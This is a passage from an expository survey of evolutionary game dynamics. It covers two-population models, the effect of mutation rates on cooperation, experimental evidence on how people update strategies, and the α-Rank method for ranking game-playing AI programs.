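When mutations are rare, a mutant almost always takes over or dies out before another appears in either population. Each move of the embedded chain therefore changes one population's strategy, and changing both takes two moves. If population $i$ has $N_i$ members, $K_i$ strategies and mutation rate $\mu_i$, the weight of a move in that population is $N_i\mu_i/K_i$ times the probability that the mutant takes over.

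That chance is easier to compute than in a single population. Buyers interact only with sellers, who all behave alike until one buyer strategy has replaced the other. A new buyer strategy therefore has the same payoff advantage whether one buyer or nearly all of them use it, so the earlier closed form for a constant advantage always applies. The correction for not meeting oneself is unnecessary, because nobody meets members of their own population. Even the Wright–Fisher process becomes manageable, because population geneticists have an accurate approximation for a constant advantage.

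One could instead put all players in one population and give each a strategy with one part for each role. Veller and Hayward argue that this gives the same result in the limit if the two parts mutate independently, because the population then almost never varies in both parts at once.

### A contract that suits one side

Suppose a buyer and a seller can each use one of two contracts, and a deal goes through only if both use the same one. Contract A gives the buyer 5 and the seller 1. Contract B gives each of them 2. Without a deal, both get 0.

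All-A and all-B are both strict equilibria, and between them lie two mismatched profiles. With 20 players on each side and $\beta=0.1$, the eight possible moves are:

| Current profile | Newcomer | Payoff lead | Chance of taking over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All A | buyer with B | −5 | 0.00003 |
| All A | seller with B | −1 | 0.0165 |
| All B | buyer with A | −2 | 0.0041 |
| All B | seller with A | −2 | 0.0041 |
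| Buyers A, sellers B | buyer with B | 2 | 0.185 |
| Buyers A, sellers B | seller with A | 1 | 0.110 |
| Buyers B, sellers A | buyer with A | 5 | 0.393 |
| Buyers B, sellers A | seller with B | 2 | 0.185 |

All-A is vulnerable on the sellers' side because a seller who switches to B loses only 1. Sellers therefore occasionally drift to B against selection, after which either the buyers also switch to B or the sellers return to A. All-B has no such vulnerability, since a deviator on either side loses 2.

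As $N$ grows, the chance of a takeover that costs the newcomer a loss of $\ell$ falls like $e^{-\beta\ell N}$, while moves out of the mismatched profiles keep a chance that does not shrink. The cheapest tree leading to all-B therefore costs $\beta$ and the cheapest tree leading to all-A costs $2\beta$. In a large population, the profile that prevails is the one whose smallest loss from deviating is larger. Here that is all-B, and the odds of finding all-A rather than all-B shrink to about $3e^{-\beta(N-1)}$. The numbers at $\beta=0.1$ bear this out:

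| Players on each side | All A | All B | Mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| 10 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 20 | 29% | 68% | 3% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 97.8% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.015% | 99.985% | below 0.001% |

All-A is ahead in the smallest population because selection there is weak. Expanding the balance conditions for small $\beta$ shows that weak selection favors the state with the larger sum of the two losses, which is $5+1=6$ for A and $2+2=4$ for B.

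In games with two roles, risk dominance compares the products of the losses rather than the smallest loss or the sum (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026, *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*). The products are $5\times1=5$ for A and $2\times2=4$ for B, so A is risk-dominant but still loses in a large population. In a symmetric game the two sides have equal losses, so all three criteria agree.

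When players choose best replies and occasionally make mistakes, the outcome is the opposite of the one under copying. Mohammadi and colleagues count the mistakes needed to leave each state in two populations of such players. With a hundred players on each side, all-B is abandoned once 29 sellers try A, because A is then the better choice for every buyer and the remaining sellers follow the buyers. Leaving all-A takes 34 buyers trying B. All-B is easier to leave, so all-A prevails as mistakes become rare. A little algebra shows that, for two large populations of equal size, the count always favours the profile with the larger product of losses.

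Under best reply, a minority of deviating sellers can get the buyers to switch, and the other sellers then switch in response. Under copying with rare mutation, the deviating sellers get no help from the buyers and have to take over their own population while losing money. The number of sellers needed to change the buyers' best reply therefore doesn't matter.

The best-reply result also depends on attitudes to risk, the main subject of Mohammadi and colleagues' paper. In their model, a risk-averse player gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Setting the buyers' risk parameter to −0.5 raises from 29 to 41 the number of sellers needed to make the buyers switch, and all-B prevails instead.

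### Three games from economics

Veller and Hayward apply the method to three games that economists already knew well. The first is the battle of the sexes, in which men and women want to attend the same event but the men prefer rugby and the women ballet. Each side earns 2 at its favourite event and 1 at the other, provided they meet. Under the Moran process with fitness $1+\eta\pi$ and equal populations, the shares are proportional to

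| Men | Women | Relative share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ballet | ballet | 1 |
| rugby | rugby | 1 |
| rugby | ballet | $(1+\eta)^{-(N-1)}$ |
| ballet | rugby | $(1+2\eta)^{-(N-1)}$ |

The smallest loss is 1 at both equilibria, so neither is favoured over the other. With $N=20$ and $\eta=0.1$, the populations spend 46 per cent of the time at each equilibrium. They spend 7 per cent with everybody alone at their own favourite event, and 1 per cent with everybody alone at the other side's favourite.

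The second game comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A sender knows which of three equally likely situations holds and sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision. The message does not directly affect either player's payoff. The sender's preferred decision is higher than the receiver's by $\gamma$. The game has many equilibria, including one in which the sender always sends the same message and the receiver ignores it. Crawford and Sobel argued rather informally that the most informative equilibrium is the most plausible.

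The results under imitation mostly match the equilibria. With a hundred players on each side and $\eta=1$ (now with exponential fitness), fully informative signalling dominates for $\gamma$ below 0.4, partly informative signalling between 0.4 and 1, and uninformative signalling above 1. However, full information is still an equilibrium up to $\gamma=0.5$, and the partly informative equilibria disappear at 0.75, though signalling of that form remains common above that value.

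The third is the beer–quiche game of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps. One player is surly with probability 0.9 and a wimp otherwise. Surly types prefer beer for breakfast, and wimps prefer quiche. The other player sees the breakfast but not the type, and decides whether to start a fight, which benefits them only against a wimp. Both types drink beer in one equilibrium and eat quiche in another. In each, the threat of a fight deters them from choosing the other breakfast. Cho and Kreps ruled out the quiche equilibrium with a demanding argument about what a rational player should infer from an unexpected breakfast.

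Players who imitate also avoid the quiche equilibrium, whose share is low at every population size studied. But they do not always stay at the beer equilibrium. When everyone drinks beer, the threat to fight quiche-eaters is never carried out, so it can disappear by drift. Wimps then do slightly better with quiche (3 on average instead of 2.9), the threat becomes worthwhile again, and beer returns. With fewer than about 20 players on each side at $\eta=0.2$, the most common profile is one in which wimps eat quiche and get into fights, which is not an equilibrium. In larger populations, selection is better at removing strategies with such small disadvantages, and the beer equilibrium is the most common.

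### When one side is larger or mutates more often

The two populations can differ in size. In the contract game, the barrier to leaving a profile is the smaller of the two sides' values of loss times population size, because the exponent contains this product. With $N_b$ buyers and $N_s$ sellers, the barrier is the smaller of $5N_b$ and $N_s$ for all-A, and the smaller of $2N_b$ and $2N_s$ for all-B. All-A therefore prevails in large populations if there are more than twice as many sellers as buyers. At $\beta=0.1$, the process spends 99 per cent of the time in all-A with 20 buyers and 100 sellers, and 79 per cent in all-B with 100 buyers and 20 sellers.

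Having a larger population thus hurts the sellers, who prefer B. They would have to abandon A first, and selection in a large population is too effective for that to happen. Making sellers respond more strongly to payoffs has the same effect.

Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann had found such an advantage of slow evolution in a model of infinite populations and named it the Red King effect. In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) asked which causes of slow evolution produce the effect when two species benefit from cooperating but prefer different arrangements. They studied the battle of the sexes with a payoff of $k$ to both sides when each does what the other prefers. The smaller population, or the one under weaker selection, does better in the long run if $k$ is small and worse if $k$ is large (above about 1). For two populations of 100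 with selection intensity 0.15 and $k=0.8$, raising one side's intensity to 0.16 lowers its odds of getting its preferred outcome by 30 per cent.

In the short run the results are often reversed, because they depend on which side adapts first rather than which side is harder to dislodge. As in the stag hunt, the short run can last a very long time, and Veller and colleagues consider the stationary distribution irrelevant for coordination between large populations under strong selection.

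Mutation rates matter much less in coordination games. Every switch between all-A and all-B requires one takeover among the buyers and one among the sellers, whichever way it goes, so faster mutation on one side speeds up switches in both directions. With 20 players on each side of the contract game, the odds for all-B are 2.4 to 1. They become 2.5 to 1 if buyers mutate a hundred times as often as sellers, and 2.1 to 1 in the opposite case. In the game that Veller and colleagues studied, the effect cancels exactly when the populations are otherwise alike. (This concerns a rate that applies to a whole population. If users of one strategy mutate less than users of another, the shares shift as they do in a single population.)

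In a game of conflict, one side wins when the strategies match and the other when they differ, as when a parasite has to match its host's defences. The losing side always gains by switching, so no pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and the side that finds its next strategy sooner spends less time losing. If one of two otherwise identical populations mutates $r$ times as often, the ratio of its winning to its losing time approaches $r$ as the populations grow. For 50 players on each side, a selection intensity of 0.05 and $r=10$, the ratio is 5.3. Larger size, stronger selection and shorter generations also help a population spend more time winning. The populations reach their long-run behaviour much sooner than in coordination games, since no takeover has to go against selection.

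### Trust between investors and trustees

In the trust game, an investor with one unit of money sends a fraction $p$ of it to a trustee. This amount is multiplied by $b$ on the way, and the trustee returns a fraction $r$ of what arrives. The investor ends up with $1-p+pbr$ and the trustee with $pb(1-r)$. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish investor sends nothing. In experiments, however, people send and return substantial amounts.

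Models without separate roles have trouble explaining trust. *To Be a Truster or Not to Be* (2024) finds that investment dies out in a well-mixed population when every player in a group is both investor and trustee. Lim (2020), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters*, put investors and trustees in separate populations, with $b=3$ and 11 possible levels each of trust $p$ and repayment $r$, giving 121 profiles. When both populations have 50 members and a selection intensity of 0.05, little changes, and trustees in the most common profile return nothing. When the trustees' selection intensity is ten times lower, the most common profile combines full trust with nearly full repayment. Trust and repayment also rise when the trustee population is much smaller than the investor population.

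The mechanism is easiest to see with two strategies on each side. Investors send everything or nothing, and trustees return two thirds or nothing. Under the Fermi rule with 50 players on each side and $\beta=0.1$ for both, the populations spend 6 per cent of their time with both investment and repayment and 69 per cent with neither. Lowering the trustees' $\beta$ to 0.001 changes these shares to 41 and 43 per cent. Trustees now drift between honesty and dishonesty almost regardless of payoff. Investors still respond to payoffs, so they invest while the trustees happen to be honest and stop when they are not.

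So honesty never becomes profitable for a trustee in this model. It persists because trustees barely react to what they could earn by being dishonest, so the result explains trust only where such a weak reaction is plausible. The average levels of trust and repayment are also more reliable than the most common profile, which Lim found changes with how finely the model divides $p$ and $r$.

Veller and Hayward's rough rule for two populations is that mutation is rare enough when $2\mu N^2$ is small. This is about the chance of a second mutation during a contest that lasts about $N$ generations. Lim checked the trust game by simulation with 50 investors and 10 trustees. Both populations were uniform 98 per cent of the time at a mutation rate of 0.0001, 82 per cent at 0.001 and 15 per cent at 0.01. Even at 0.01, the embedded chain roughly predicted the share of uniform time spent in each profile.

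Liu and Chen (2022), in *Conditional investment strategy in evolutionary trust games with repeated group interactions*, doubt that rare mutation suits social learning and don't assume it. In their model, investors play repeatedly and keep investing only if enough trustees in their group are trustworthy. Trust becomes common because these investors reward honesty, not because trustees ignore payoffs. Investors and trustees also belong to one population and can copy each other's roles, so the model doesn't test Lim's explanation.

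## Frequent mutation: what people do in experiments and how outcomes change

Liu and Chen's doubt about rare mutation in social learning has experimental support. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) had 400 students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16. Each student had four neighbours on a four-by-four grid whose edges wrapped round, and chose once per round whether to cooperate or defect with all four. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each and two defectors 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator nothing. After each of the 25 rounds, the students saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while in ten control groups the neighbours changed every round.

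### How often people switch without copying anyone

When a player and all four neighbours have just made the same choice, the player has no neighbour to copy a different choice from, so a switch corresponds to a mutation in the models. In the groups with fixed neighbours, cooperators in this position switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, and defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time. The figure for cooperators is based on only 45 decisions, compared with 1,400 for defectors.

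Without selection, a well-mixed group of 16 is uniform 99 per cent of the time only if such switches happen less than about once in 10,000 decisions. The measured rate is more than 2,000 times as high. It is about ten times $1/(N\ln N)$, and the rare-mutation approximation holds only for rates well below that. If all 16 players made the same choice, there would be about a 1 per cent chance that none of them switched in the next round.

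The students experimented less as they went on. At first, 38 per cent of all choices differed from what the most successful player nearby had done. This proportion fell by about 4 per cent per round, which leaves 15 per cent in the last round. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* points out that most models instead keep the exploration rate constant.

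Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same data along with the control groups. Exploration fell over time in both treatments but remained substantial, with no significant difference between them. They also found that the students copied each other less than the first analysis suggests. Defection was almost always the most successful choice nearby, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, appeared to be copying their most successful neighbour. When they shuffled the neighbourhoods in the data, which rules out real copying, the apparent rate of copying fell only slightly. They add that people in other experiments, some with far more players, also switched to choices that none of their neighbours had made.

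But these figures count changes of action, which are not always changes of strategy. A student who defects among cooperators may be exploiting them on purpose, as Traulsen and colleagues acknowledge. Grujić and colleagues also found that when more of their neighbours had cooperated, students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again, while students who had just defected were less likely to cooperate. Someone who follows such a rule changes actions often without ever changing the rule. The experiment therefore rules out rare mutation only for models in which the strategies are simply "cooperate" and "defect". Neither analysis measures how often people replace one rule for a repeated game with another.

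### Two strategies: the ranking survives

In the stag hunt under the Fermi rule, the mutation rate did not affect which convention was more common. The proof by Antal and colleagues covers any game with two strategies and any well-mixed process in which the count changes by at most one at a time, provided that:

- payoffs add up over encounters, so that A's lead is a linear function of the number of A-players;
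- the two strategies differ only through this lead, and otherwise spread in the same way;
- mutations from A to B are as likely as mutations from B to A.

The Moran process with the usual fitness meets the second condition only under weak selection.

The result applies only to the ranking of strategies, and the rest of the outcome can change a great deal. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, defectors make up 80 per cent of the population on average when mutation is very rare, 69 per cent at $\mu=0.1$ and half at $\mu=1$. In the hawk–dove game with a resource worth 3, hawks are more common than doves at every mutation rate, but more frequent mutation replaces the all-hawk population with a mixture of hawks and doves.

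### Three or more strategies

With more strategies, the ranking itself can depend on the mutation rate. For weak selection and a large population, Antal and colleagues showed that strategy $k$ has more than its equal share on average if

$$L_k+N\mu H_k>0,\qquad H_k=\frac1{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(a_{kj}-a_{ij}).$$

$L_k$ is the sum of pairwise comparisons that determines which strategies do well when mutation is rare. $H_k$ is the average payoff of $k$ against an even mixture of all the strategies, minus the average payoff of the members of that mixture. When mutation is frequent, the population is always close to an even mixture, so $H_k$ determines which strategies do well.

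Why the two terms combine in this way becomes clear from drawing three players at random. Selection compares a $k$-player with a rival, and both earn their payoffs from opponents, so its average effect depends on a $k$-player, a rival and an opponent. Trace each of the three back, from copy to copy, to the last mutation in its line. There are three possibilities:

- If all three go back to the same mutation, they use the same strategy and there is no payoff difference.
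- If two of them share a mutation and the third does not, at most two strategies are involved. Adding up the possible pairings gives $L_k$.
- If they go back to three different mutations, their strategies are independent random draws, and the average payoff difference gives $H_k$.

Under weak selection, these possibilities have nearly the same probabilities as without selection, and the last term then has $N\mu$ times the weight of the second. The average share of strategy $k$ is

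$$\frac1K\left(1+\beta N\,\frac{L_k+N\mu H_k}{(1+N\mu)(2+N\mu)}\right),$$

as long as $\mu$ itself is small. This is for the Moran process. Under the Fermi rule, players with equal payoffs copy each other only half the time, so mutation counts for twice as much and $2N\mu$ replaces $N\mu$.

With two strategies, $H_k$ is exactly half of $L_k$. The two terms always have the same sign, so the mutation rate cannot change the ranking. With three strategies they can disagree, as in this game from the same paper, in which non-participants earn nothing and nobody earns anything from them:

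| | against cooperator | against defector | against non-participant | $L_k$ | $H_k$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator earns | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| Defector earns | 11 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Non-participant earns | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.00 | −2.67 |

Defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators when they meet a participant. When mutation is rare, cooperators are still the most common, because they replace non-participants more easily than defectors do. When mutation is frequent, everyone faces much the same mixture of opponents, and the extra payoff puts defectors ahead. Cooperators and defectors are equally common at $N\mu=2$, which is a mutation rate of 2 per cent for a hundred players. The differences are small, however, and frequent mutation brings all the shares closer together. With $\beta N=0.1$, cooperators lead defectors by 37.8 to 35.6 per cent in the limit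 of rare mutation, and defectors lead by 33.8 to 33.7 per cent at $N\mu=10$.

The same calculation for ALLC, ALLD and TFT, with the payoffs used earlier and no cost for TFT, shows that TFT is more common than ALLD only if

$$N\mu<\frac{m-10}{5},$$

where $m$ is the number of rounds. The limit is 2 for twenty rounds and 18 for a hundred. Mutation keeps supplying unconditional cooperators, whom ALLD exploits and TFT does not. Under weak selection, then, more mutation helps defectors in this game. Under stronger selection it can do the opposite.

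### Punishment without the option to stay out

Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, took the public goods game with punishers and varied the mutation rate. They kept the population size, payoffs and fines of Hauert and colleagues' model and used the limit of strong imitation. The most common strategy was:

| Strategies in the game | Rare mutation | Frequent mutation |
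| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperators, defectors | defectors | defectors |
| Cooperators, defectors, punishers | defectors | cooperators |
| The same three and non-participants | punishers | cooperators |

When mutation is rare, punishers depend on non-participants to displace the defectors first, but when it is frequent, random exploration supplies the punishers. In a large population, a contributor earns 0.4 less than a defector before fines, and a defector's average fine is four times the share of punishers, so contributing is better once punishers make up a tenth of the population. With three strategies, exploration keeps the share of each at $\mu/3$ or more, however badly it does, which guarantees enough punishers from about $\mu=0.3$. Plain cooperators benefit most because the fines protect them and they don't pay for them. At $\mu=0.5$, copying and exploration balance at about 58 per cent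 cooperators, 24 per cent punishers and 18 per cent defectors.

At lower mutation rates, the outcome can depend on history. At $\mu=0.18$ the population has two stable mixtures, one mostly cooperators and one mostly defectors, and chance moves it from one to the other.

Mutation rates this high are plausible for such experiments. Traulsen and colleagues mention that about 20 per cent of people contribute in compulsory public goods games without punishment, even though defection dominates. Their imitation rule would produce that share in a large population only if $\mu$ were about 0.35. The students who switched a quarter of the time correspond to $\mu=0.5$, because a random draw between two strategies leaves the current one unchanged half the time.

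The result depends on which strategies people explore. In this model's three-strategy game, a third of random draws produce someone who pays to punish defectors, and none produce someone who punishes cooperators. If explorers fined contributors as often and as heavily as defectors, the fines would cancel out and defection would regain its advantage of 0.4. Rand and Nowak's objection to the rare-mutation model therefore applies here too, perhaps more strongly, because exploration rather than success keeps punishers in the population.

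### Reciprocity with moderate mutation

In repeated games with rare mutation, win-stay lose-shift prevails only if the benefit of cooperation is more than twice its cost. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) simulates the same kind of game at higher mutation rates and finds that cooperation can prevail even when the benefit only slightly exceeds the cost.

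Their players' strategies consist of two probabilities of cooperating, one for when the other player's last move was to cooperate and one for when it was to defect. Mutants draw both at random. With 100 players and $\beta=10$, cooperation is common at a mutation rate of about 0.01. It falls towards zero when mutation is much rarer, around 0.0001, and when it is somewhat more frequent, above about 0.1. At $\mu=1$, every choice of strategy is random and players cooperate half the time.

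A model with only three strategies reproduces this pattern. Players always defect (ALLD), always cooperate (ALLC) or use generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), which forgives one defection in ten. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.7 and raises the other player's by 1. Below a mutation rate of about 0.004, nearly everyone defects nearly all the time. At rates between about 0.025 and 0.06, most players use GTFT and the cooperation rate is about 90 per cent.

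At low rates, defection returns through the familiar cycle, with GTFT in place of TFT. Moderate mutation disrupts this cycle in two places.

In a population of 100 made up of GTFT players and defectors, the GTFT players earn more than the defectors only once they number at least 28. If mutation is rare, the descendants of a single GTFT player have to reach that number by luck. More frequent mutation keeps adding new GTFT players to those descendants.

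In a population of GTFT players, mutation keeps producing a few defectors. ALLC players lose 0.7 every round against a defector, while GTFT players lose only 0.07 on average, so the two strategies are no longer neutral towards each other. If exactly one defector were always present, an ALLC player would take over from the GTFT players about once in 8,000 attempts, compared with once in a hundred under pure drift. A small but steady supply of defectors protects cooperation by removing the unconditional cooperators who would let many more defectors in.

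This effect requires all three strategies. With only ALLD and GTFT, Tkadlec and colleagues found neither the fall in cooperation at high mutation rates nor the peak at moderate ones, because the two-strategy model has no drift towards ALLC for mutation to prevent.

### Larger populations

Martin Nowak's *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (August 2026) extends these simulations to populations of up to 100,000. Computing every pairwise payoff would take too long at that size, so each player chooses one random partner for an infinitely repeated game and plays two games on average. All players then update at once, by mutation or by the Fermi rule. The basic strategies have four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

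Nowak looked most closely at games in which cooperating costs nearly as much as it gives, for example 0.95 for a benefit of 1. Populations in such games alternate between periods of cooperation and periods of defection. He counted a population as cooperative from the moment its average payoff rose above 90 per cent of the way from the minimum to the maximum until it fell below 70 per cent. A defective period began below 10 per cent and ended above 30 per cent. For $N=1{,}000$ and $\beta=100$, the results were:

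| Mutation rate | How the population spends its time |
| --- | --- |
| below 0.0001 | more of it defecting than cooperating, very little in between |
| 0.005 to 0.05 | nearly all of it cooperating |
| above 0.05 | nearly all of it in between |

(Selection is less extreme than $\beta=100$ suggests. At a cost of 0.95, two cooperators earn only 0.05 more per round than two defectors.)

The lengths of the periods support the explanation from the smaller model. Defection ends when mutation produces a cluster of players with strategies similar to tit-for-tat, so defective periods become shorter as mutation becomes more frequent, at every population size that Nowak compared. Cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift towards too much leniency. With 500 or 1,000 players, more mutation creates a diverse community of strategies that slows this drift, and cooperative periods stay as long or become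 longer until mutation overwhelms selection. With 100 players, more mutation makes cooperative periods shorter. Average payoff in these small populations still peaks at an intermediate mutation rate, but the peak is much lower and narrower.

With populations of 1,000 or 10,000, cooperation remained high up to a cost of 0.997. The larger population did better when the number of mutants per generation was the same. Stronger selection also helped up to a point, but at $\beta=10{,}000$ the range of favourable mutation rates narrowed, because a population needs some randomness to escape defection.

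These results do not yet explain why people cooperate. If the students switched strategies as often as they switched actions, $\mu$ would be about 0.5, ten times the upper end of Nowak's cooperative range (0.005 to 0.05). The high measured rates are a good reason to abandon the rare-mutation limit, and Tkadlec and colleagues cite them as a reason to study frequent mutation. It remains unknown whether people change their strategies for repeated games at a rate within Nowak's range.

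### Which conclusions carry over

The rare-mutation limit still describes many genetic models well. For social learning, a result derived only in this limit shows how one strategy can replace another, but it doesn't predict what a population of experimenting people will do. A threshold such as "cooperation requires a benefit of twice the cost" depends on the limit and on the strategies in the model, and it can disappear at a mutation rate of 1 per cent. García and Traulsen similarly hold that limits in general, including weak selection and large populations, often have no direct relevance to the real world but help us understand a wider range of cases.

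Rare-mutation results are safest to carry over to frequent mutation when they rank two strategies under the conditions above. With three or more strategies, more mutation can help or hurt cooperative strategies. It hurts TFT in the weak-selection formula but helps reciprocators in the simulations by Tkadlec and colleagues, so one cannot correct a rare-mutation result by assuming that mutation favours cooperation.

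The obvious way to check a rare-mutation result is to simulate the model at several mutation rates, which takes little compute when there are few strategies. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* uses the embedded chain to compare rewards with punishments for firms that choose between technologies. Simulating its hundred firms and eight strategies at mutation rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 would show whether rewards still do better when firms experiment more often.

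Such a simulation needs a rule for which strategies mutants adopt, and this rule can matter as much as the mutation rate. In Nowak's simulations, each of the four probabilities in a new strategy is equally likely to be close to 0, close to 1, or drawn uniformly at random. He chose this rule because most of the important strategies, including TFT and win-stay lose-shift, have probabilities near 0 or 1. When he drew all the probabilities uniformly, populations reached the maximum payoff in few of the games he studied. Allowing only values close to 0 or 1 also worked badly for strategies that remember one round, but well for those that remember two.

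Tkadlec and colleagues drew the probabilities uniformly and still found that moderate mutation promotes cooperation, so this effect does not depend on favouring extreme strategies. However, the claim that evolution leads to the maximum payoff in nearly all games does depend on favouring them.

The rule for which mutants can arise also matters when mutations are rare. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen studied the eight deterministic strategies that respond only to the other player's last move. ALLD overtook TFT at a much lower selection intensity when a mutation could change only the first move or one of the two replies than when every strategy could mutate into every other. The mutation rule also had an effect in simulations at a higher mutation rate. García and Traulsen then swapped the places of two strategies in the restricted scheme,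 which changed the possible mutations but left all payoffs the same. Under strong selection, the most common strategy after the swap was one that defects once and cooperates ever after.

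## AI systems: ranking game-playing agents and evolving their written principles

The best-known application of the rare-mutation chain to AI is *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019), which uses an imaginary population to rank game-playing programs. A program ranks high if a population that copies successful programs would spend much of its time using it. Whether mutation is rare enough matters only for a real population. Here the limit of rare mutation is part of the ranking's definition, so there is no actual mutation rate to compare it with.

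### How α-Rank works

The strategies in α-Rank are whole programs, such as different versions of the Go program AlphaGo, and the payoffs are their average results against each other. Each seat in the game has its own population, as buyers and sellers did in the contract game, so a homogeneous state assigns one program to each seat. The chain works as it did in that game, and its stationary distribution gives the scores. The α in the name is the selection intensity, written β here.

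Symmetric two-player games need only one population, with one state per program. The payoff lead is then what the newcomer earns against the incumbent minus what the incumbent earns against the newcomer, so results between copies of the same program don't count. This is harmless for win rates, because if copies win equally often against each other, the lead in the earlier one-population model is also constant, only about half as large. It would matter in the stag hunt, where a stag hunter earns 0 against a hare hunter, who earns 3. Hare hunting would rank first however much a successful stag hunt yields.

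### Cycles and strong selection

The Elo system, the usual way to rank players, gives each one a number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. In rock-paper-scissors all three strategies get the same number, so Elo predicts an even contest for every pair, although one side always wins. The rare-mutation chain preserves who beats whom. Paper takes over from rock, scissors from paper and rock from scissors, and each has a share of one third.

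Omidshafiei and colleagues also studied a biased version, in which the Nash equilibrium plays rock 1/16 of the time, paper 5/8 and scissors 5/16. One set of payoffs with this equilibrium gives rock 1 for beating scissors, paper 0.5 for beating rock and scissors 0.1 for beating paper, with the loser losing the same amount. For a population of 50, the shares are:

| Selection intensity | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
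| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 19% | 67% | 14% |
| 10 | 32% | 37% | 32% |
| very large | 33% | 33% | 33% |

At moderate selection intensity, the paper strategy does best because the only strategy that beats it has a small advantage and often fails to take over. Under very strong selection, any newcomer with an advantage takes over, so the size of the advantage no longer matters.

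α-Rank uses this strong-selection end of the range. Its scores then depend only on the response graph, which has an arrow from one state to another if the player who switches does at least as well. The population ends up in a part of the graph that it can't leave, which may be a single state or a cycle. If there are several such parts, the infinite-intensity chain has no unique stationary distribution. Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore keep the intensity finite and raise it until the ranking stops changing.

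Among seven versions of AlphaGo, the one that combined all three of the program's main components received the whole distribution. Among 56 snapshots of AlphaZero taken while it was learning chess, the last scored 39 per cent and the runner-up 22 per cent, which points to cycles or near-ties at the top. A snapshot from 86 per cent of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones. In a simulated soccer game, six of the ten agents kept a positive share, and there were many cycles.

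These scores don't measure skill in the ordinary sense. A program that beats every rival 51 per cent of the time gets the whole distribution, as does one that wins 99 per cent of the time. Scores within a cycle also depend on which programs are included, even when no program's skill changes. If we add an exact copy of rock to rock-paper-scissors, scissors can be replaced by two strategies instead of one. Under strong selection, the shares become 40 per cent for paper and 20 per cent each for scissors and the two rocks.

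### Cost and noisy results

The method can require a lot of computation because, with $k$ programs for each of $n$ seats, the chain has $k^n$ states. Omidshafiei and colleagues called the method tractable because its running time is polynomial in the number of states. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019), in *α^α-Rank*, objected that this number is exponential in the number of players. They also conjectured that finding the top-ranked state is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general algorithm is likely to exist. The two groups measure the size of the problem differently, and Yang and colleagues' measure is the relevant one for someone who has to run the games. Their approximate solver avoids storing the full transition matrix and handled about 33 million states.

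Sampling noise can distort the ranking even when there are few programs. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C 51 per cent of the time. A's score is then 100 per cent. If a sample of games happens to show C beating A 51 per cent of the time, the three form a cycle and A's score drops to 33 per cent. Under strong selection, the ranking depends on which program wins each matchup more often, not on the margin, so it is very sensitive to noise in close matchups.

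*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) gives a number of games that is enough to get every comparison right. The number grows as the inverse square of the smallest payoff gap. With ten programs, two seats, payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 7,200 games for each of the 100 pairings if the smallest gap is 0.1, and 180,000 if it is 0.02. If two payoffs are exactly equal, no adaptive procedure is sure to finish.

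The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and choosing which games to play can improve on it. Rowland and colleagues stop sampling a comparison once the confidence intervals of its two payoffs no longer overlap. They also show how to turn the remaining uncertainty about payoffs into a range for each score. Some comparisons barely affect the ranking, so *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) picks the game expected to provide the most information about the ranking itself.

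### Who uses it now

α-Rank is still in use for comparing algorithms. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies it to games that unfold over time, where it ranks combinations of one policy per player. In a larger application, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had language models write search algorithms and compared the results with 15 established ones in more than 400 games. They chose α-Rank because algorithms can beat each other in cycles and because scores from different games are not on a common scale. They used only the order that α-Rank gave within each game, treated it as a ballot, and looked for overall ratings that agreed with as many pairwise preferences on the ballots as possible. The new algorithms ranked above PUCT, the standard search rule of AlphaZero,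 in 69 per cent of games.

For two-player games, Li and colleagues played at least 100 matches per pair of algorithms, which leaves a standard error of up to five percentage points in a win rate. A close ranking in any one game is therefore unreliable. Hundreds of ballots reduce the problem, since errors in different games should partly cancel.

α-Rank has not replaced single ratings, however. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe the leaderboard that Google DeepMind and Kaggle run for language models that play games. It fits one rating per model across ten games with the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to Elo. Such a rating can't represent a cycle, but it does take account of how often one model beats another. The leaderboard also gives separate results for each game.

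### Agents that can refuse to trade

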